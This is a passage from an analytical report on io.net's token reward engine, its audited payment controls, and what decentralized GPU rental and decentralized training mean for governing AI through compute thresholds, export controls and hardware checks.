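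In a good hour customers pay $600, so ψ is 1.2 and $100 is left over, enough to buy 1,000 IO. According to CoinDesk Research, the engine adds the leftover revenue to the new tokens that suppliers didn't need, burns at least half of the total, and puts the rest in reserve. Here the leftover revenue and 1,500 new tokens add up to 2,500 IO. If the engine burns half of that, or 1,250 IO, the token supply still grows by 250. At that burn rate, the supply shrinks only when the leftover revenue is worth more than the new tokens, which in this example means customers paying more than $650.

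In a bad hour, customers pay only $400, and ψ is 0.8. The Reward Vault has to supply the missing $100, or 1,000 IO. The vault is receiving 1,500 new tokens, so it can cover this and still grow.

If the token price halves to 5 cents during the bad hour, suppliers are still due $500, but that is now 10,000 IO, and covering the missing $100 takes 2,000 IO from the vault. The vault was gaining 500 IO an hour and is now losing 500. Suppliers who sell their tokens at once are unaffected. The risk has moved to the reserves and to everyone else who holds IO, because the engine pays out more tokens when the price falls.

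If the "active" machines in *N* include idle ones that pass the hourly test, as they did under the old rewards, a fake GPU that passes still earns money and raises *H*, which leaves less revenue to burn.

### The simulations and their limits

CryptoEcon Lab, a firm that studies token economies, tested the design in simulations. In one, demand fell by 55 per cent, and the engine drew on its reserves to keep suppliers' returns stable. In another, the token price fell by 50 per cent, and the engine issued more tokens to keep the dollar payments steady.

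Both results follow almost directly from the design if the reserves are large enough and the slump is short enough. A harder test would combine the two shocks. In the example above, a 55 per cent fall from $600 leaves a gap of $230 an hour, which is 2,300 IO at the original token price, or 4,600 IO if the price halves. The two shocks could plausibly occur together, because CoinDesk Research finds that the network's earnings have moved broadly in line with the token price.

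CryptoEcon Lab also simulated a long period with no demand. The system avoided building up debts because its obligations shrank as GPUs left. But the engine was supposed to prevent suppliers from leaving.

A real test has already begun. IO traded at about 18 cents on 17 June 2026, six days after the launch, according to *io.net Self Reported Market Capitalization Achieves $62.31 Million (IO)* (Garza, 2026). Its price has since fallen by more than half, slightly more than in the simulated crash. io.net does not appear to have published figures showing whether suppliers' dollar income held up.

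io.net itself names a slower danger, which it calls vault drift: if it sets emissions too low, the reserves can run down even in normal times. Its remedy is to adjust the emissions, burns and fees by hand.

### Who controls the payments

io.net describes the engine as autonomous and as a way to achieve stability without central control. The security firm Dedaub, which io.net hired to audit the code, describes something more ordinary. In Dedaub's *IO.NET ~ IDE Tokenomics* (2026), the auditors explain that the program on the blockchain does not work out what any supplier has earned. io.net does that on its own servers. The program then checks that an approved person has signed the payment, that the amount is within a limit, and that the supplier hasn't already had the same payment in that period. It can establish that a supplier received one payment, but not that the amount was correct.

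The people who hold the keys to the payment wallets can also bypass all of these checks and move the money directly. io.net replied that this was by design, and that dividing powers among three keys limits the damage if one is stolen. Dedaub found no critical or high-severity flaws, and io.net fixed the two medium-severity ones. So the code may well be secure against outsiders, but suppliers still have to trust the company to count their GPUs and calculate their pay.

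### How much io.net has burned

The launch press release, which The Defiant ran as sponsored content, contradicts itself on how many tokens will be burned in the first year. It gives the figure as "a minimum of" 12 million and, further down, as "up to" 12 million.

Sources also disagree on the long-term target. CoinDesk Research gives it as at least 115 million tokens, half of the 231 million that io.net had not yet released. The io.net page *Introducing the Incentive Dynamic Engine* gives it as more than 150 million. Half of the original 300 million is 150 million, so this figure seems to include tokens that suppliers already have.

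So far io.net seems to be burning tokens slowly. CoinGecko put the total supply at 796.65 million on 30 November 2026. If burning explains the whole gap below the 800 million cap, io.net had destroyed about 3.35 million tokens since June. At that rate it would burn about 7 million in the first year, well short of 12 million. The falling price made burning tokens easier during this period, because each dollar of revenue bought more of them.

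## What decentralized GPU networks mean for governing AI through compute

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for it. Unlike data, algorithms and finished models, chips are physical objects that can't easily be copied. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so a government can detect them. It can also keep chips from a buyer by blocking the sale, and it can count chips and the operations they perform. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the best chips, so rules need to apply at only a few points.

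Most of this hardware is in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone there since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Ownership is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together used less than half of the total at the end of 2025.

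A network like io.net can draw on the rest, but so far it has attracted very little of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. Even if all 12,000 GPUs io.net counted after its April 2024 clean-up had been H100s, they would have made up less than 0.1 per cent of that stock.

### Export controls

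The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has revised the controls several times, but chips still get past them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

Rental leaves a different gap in export controls, because the chip never crosses a border. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls alone can't stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power from a cloud or combining many weaker chips. US officials have proposed rules to cover cloud services.

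io.net's gaming cards are a minor worry here, since slow links make them poor hardware for training a large model. Its H100s, H200s and B200s matter more. Aethir, a rival network, even advertises itself as a hedge against export controls. What looks like a hedge to a customer in a restricted country looks like a loophole to the government that wrote the restriction, so this kind of advertising strengthens the case for regulating rentals too.

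### Training thresholds

A training threshold places legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

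Executive Order 14110 set federal reporting rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and nothing equivalent appears to have replaced it. The European and Californian duties fall on whoever develops the model and don't make io.net responsible for what its customers train.

To see how much hardware the EU threshold implies, take an H100 that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak:

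*10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or about 6.9 million GPU-hours*

Reaching the threshold would take nearly 10,000 H100s running for 30 days. io.net's best-documented job, the Berkeley robotics project, used 12,696 GPU-hours. At the same speed per GPU, the project's eight GPUs would have performed about 1.8 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/550 of the threshold.

The network's total business comes closer to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a single customer rented all of the roughly 1,700 H100s that io.net's 2026 earnings would pay for, and they were in one place, the customer would reach the threshold in about 170 days. At the robotics project's price, this would cost $6.2 million, less than io.net's largest contract, so cost alone wouldn't keep a customer below the threshold. Finding thousands of H100s with fast links between them would be harder, and a supplier that has them is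 running a large data centre, which a government can find in the usual ways.

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models, regardless of io.net. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. That would cover more of the capable models, but it would also be closer to the amount of compute that a rental marketplace can supply.

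In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) considered the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. A reply pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest may well have used more.

Regulators could measure the model instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would apply wherever the chips were, but it would work only if the developer were willing to measure the loss and stop at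 the limit.

### What io.net knows and what it can stop

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud companies to verify who rents their machines, much as banks verify account holders. Executive Order 14110 called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

The obvious company to regulate is io.net itself, since it runs the service and takes the customer's money. It asks new customers for little more than an email address. A customer who pays by card can be traced through a bank that has checked their identity, but if the customer pays in IO or USDC, io.net may know little beyond the email address and a crypto wallet. It presumably knows far more about the business behind its $8 million contract. The hourly hardware test of suppliers' machines does not show who owns them.

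Record-keeping would require less change. Ansari rates billing records as the most readily available source of information, because cloud providers already record the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are connected. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and flag anyone who reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. io.net could do this with the records it needs for billing, but the total would leave out anything the customer rented elsewhere.

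io.net has a harder time knowing what a customer is doing with the machines. Ansari cites software that, in cooperative conditions, recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Accuracy falls when a job is spread over several providers. io.net would also have less of this data than an ordinary cloud provider, because the power meters belong to its suppliers and traffic within a cluster travels directly between the machines. When a customer uses confidential computing, encryption also prevents io.net from reading the machine's memory.

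io.net can still stop a job it doesn't understand, so a government with authority over the company could order it to end a rental. The customer might then go to Akash, where no single company could carry out such an order for every provider.

Whether a rule covers io.net also depends on the rule's definitions. Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second whose machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at full power. A cluster of scattered machines would also fall short of the connection threshold.

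### Checks built into the hardware

Some proposals would build the check into the chip, so that it works wherever the chip is. io.net already uses a simple form of this in its confidential service, where an Nvidia chip signs evidence that it is genuine and that its firmware is unaltered. The evidence doesn't include how many operations the chip has performed or who is renting it.

A chip with metering would count its operations and could stop when it reached a licensed limit. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them, so they would offer weak protection against a determined cheat. One stronger design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms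 would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The chips already on io.net would remain unmetered throughout that time.

io.net's trouble with fake GPUs shows how hard it is to verify hardware from a distance, even when the owner wants to connect it. A regulator has the opposite problem. io.net needed to catch people who claimed GPUs they didn't have, whereas a regulator needs to find GPUs that their owners don't declare.

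### Renting, distributed training and decentralized training

Policy debates often confuse renting GPUs through a marketplace with distributed or decentralized training. A marketplace such as io.net rents out machines, and the customer decides how to use them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines distributed training as one run across physically distant sites, with a central organisation in charge. In decentralized training, a community contributes the hardware and no central organisation coordinates the run. A customer could rent machines through io.net for either kind of training, but the rental itself has an operator even if the training run has no central coordinator.

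Large AI companies have their own reasons to use distributed training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a training run about 100 times the size of the one for xAI's Grok 4. It would use ten gigawatts of power, more than a company could easily secure in one place. Google DeepMind is developing methods for the same purpose, including one for training across distant data centres, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026). These companies are well known, so a regulator would know whom to question.

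The newer methods work because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before comparing results with the others. To train *Covenant-72B*, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, each participant ran 30 steps and then sent only the largest changes, in compressed form (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). An uncompressed update at four bytes per parameter would be 288 gigabytes, but compression by a factor of 146 reduces it to about 2 gigabytes. Participants also send it once every 30 steps instead of at every step.

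Kryś and colleagues worry about three consequences for regulation. A developer could split a training run among several clouds so that no provider sees a total above the threshold, and providers would notice only if they shared information. Training spread over many small sites would also be harder to detect than training in one huge data centre. And if a network had no operator, a government that wanted to shut down a dangerous model might have nobody to give the order to.

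Their main reply is that these methods change where the compute can be without reducing how much a developer needs. If anything, scattered training needs more. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites suggests a run would need six times as much compute for the same result. The largest companies can also adopt any method that proves useful, and they start with far more chips.

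### How large are decentralized runs?

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized training run completed by late 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times more.

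| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B, stopped after two days | 100 billion | About 7 × 10²⁰ | About 15,000 times smaller |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 325 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | About 21 times smaller |
| Grok 4 | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 50 times larger |

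*Agora* (2026) reports the figure for Pluralis-8B, which was measured in an open run that lasted 40 days. Orion-100B has the most parameters of the three smaller runs, but Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a test on only 1.1 billion tokens. Cruz's team rented 48 A100s from several providers and ran them in five American data centres, at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent single cluster. That was distributed training by the definitions above, and it is the closest of these examples to what a customer could do through io.net.

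Covenant-72B ran on data-centre GPUs rather than spare gaming cards. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, or roughly 160 GPUs in all, and compares the result to a standard language model of 2023 or 2024.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that decentralized training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. At the 20-fold rate, someone should have finished a run at least ten times the size of Covenant-72B by now, but nobody seems to have done so. Decentralized training still has room to grow. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, if its machines had been suited to AI training.

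McCandlish says some Claude models advanced the state of the art with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If so, the gap between decentralized runs and powerful models is smaller than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests, at less than a factor of a thousand, though the volunteers would still need Anthropic's algorithms to close it.

### Is there really no operator?

Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but the training depended on several identifiable parties. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an ordinary internet company. A validator program chose which contributions to use. Payment came through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards AI work with its own token.

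In April 2026 the developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor after a dispute about control. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people managed the network's upgrades. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over them and of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves did not directly address the accusations. If Dare is right, a regulator could have approached someone with control over Bittensor, even though its supporters described it as decentralized.

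A compute threshold would be harder to apply to a later project on the same part of Bittensor, because perhaps nobody knows how much compute went into its model. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, independent participants spent 70 days in the summer of 2026 taking turns to improve a shared model, and 203 of their versions became the new best one. The final model has about an eighth of Covenant-72B's parameters but a higher average score on 11 benchmarks. The participants chose their own hardware and methods, and the project has not published the total compute they used.

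European law partly addresses this. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP generally counts as a general-purpose model, which brings lighter duties than those for models with systemic risk. Covenant-72B exceeds that threshold. When several parties develop a model together, the project's coordinator usually counts as the provider. This rule works for Covenant AI, which has a name and a founder. It would fail for a protocol with no coordinator, but Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralized yet.

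### Should governments want compute to be concentrated?

io.net argues that a few cloud companies should not decide who gets to build AI. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, make the same argument about training: whoever has the largest clusters controls the most advanced AI. Their own experiments are very small, so they support the motive better than the method. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, presents decentralized AI as a third competitor to the United States and China. All of these authors have a product or an investment to promote, but governance researchers share some of their concern. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized training could use private data without its owners having to hand it over to a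 central company.

io.net is an awkward example for the argument, because a customer it turns away loses access to every supplier on the network at once.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes the broader objection that compute is too general to govern. Mueller argues that the same kinds of chips, networks and software serve the whole digital economy, so a government that tried to control AI through them would end up controlling computing in general. Sastry and colleagues would limit the rules to industrial quantities of data-centre chips and exempt small-scale users. They accept that this would miss small, specialised models with dangerous abilities, and that better algorithms will reduce the compute a given ability requires.

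Mueller's objection becomes stronger as thresholds fall, because each reduction affects more ordinary users. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is still far above what a student would use by renting one gaming card on io.net for a weekend. It would be reasonable to require a customer who wanted 10,000 H100s for a month to prove their identity.
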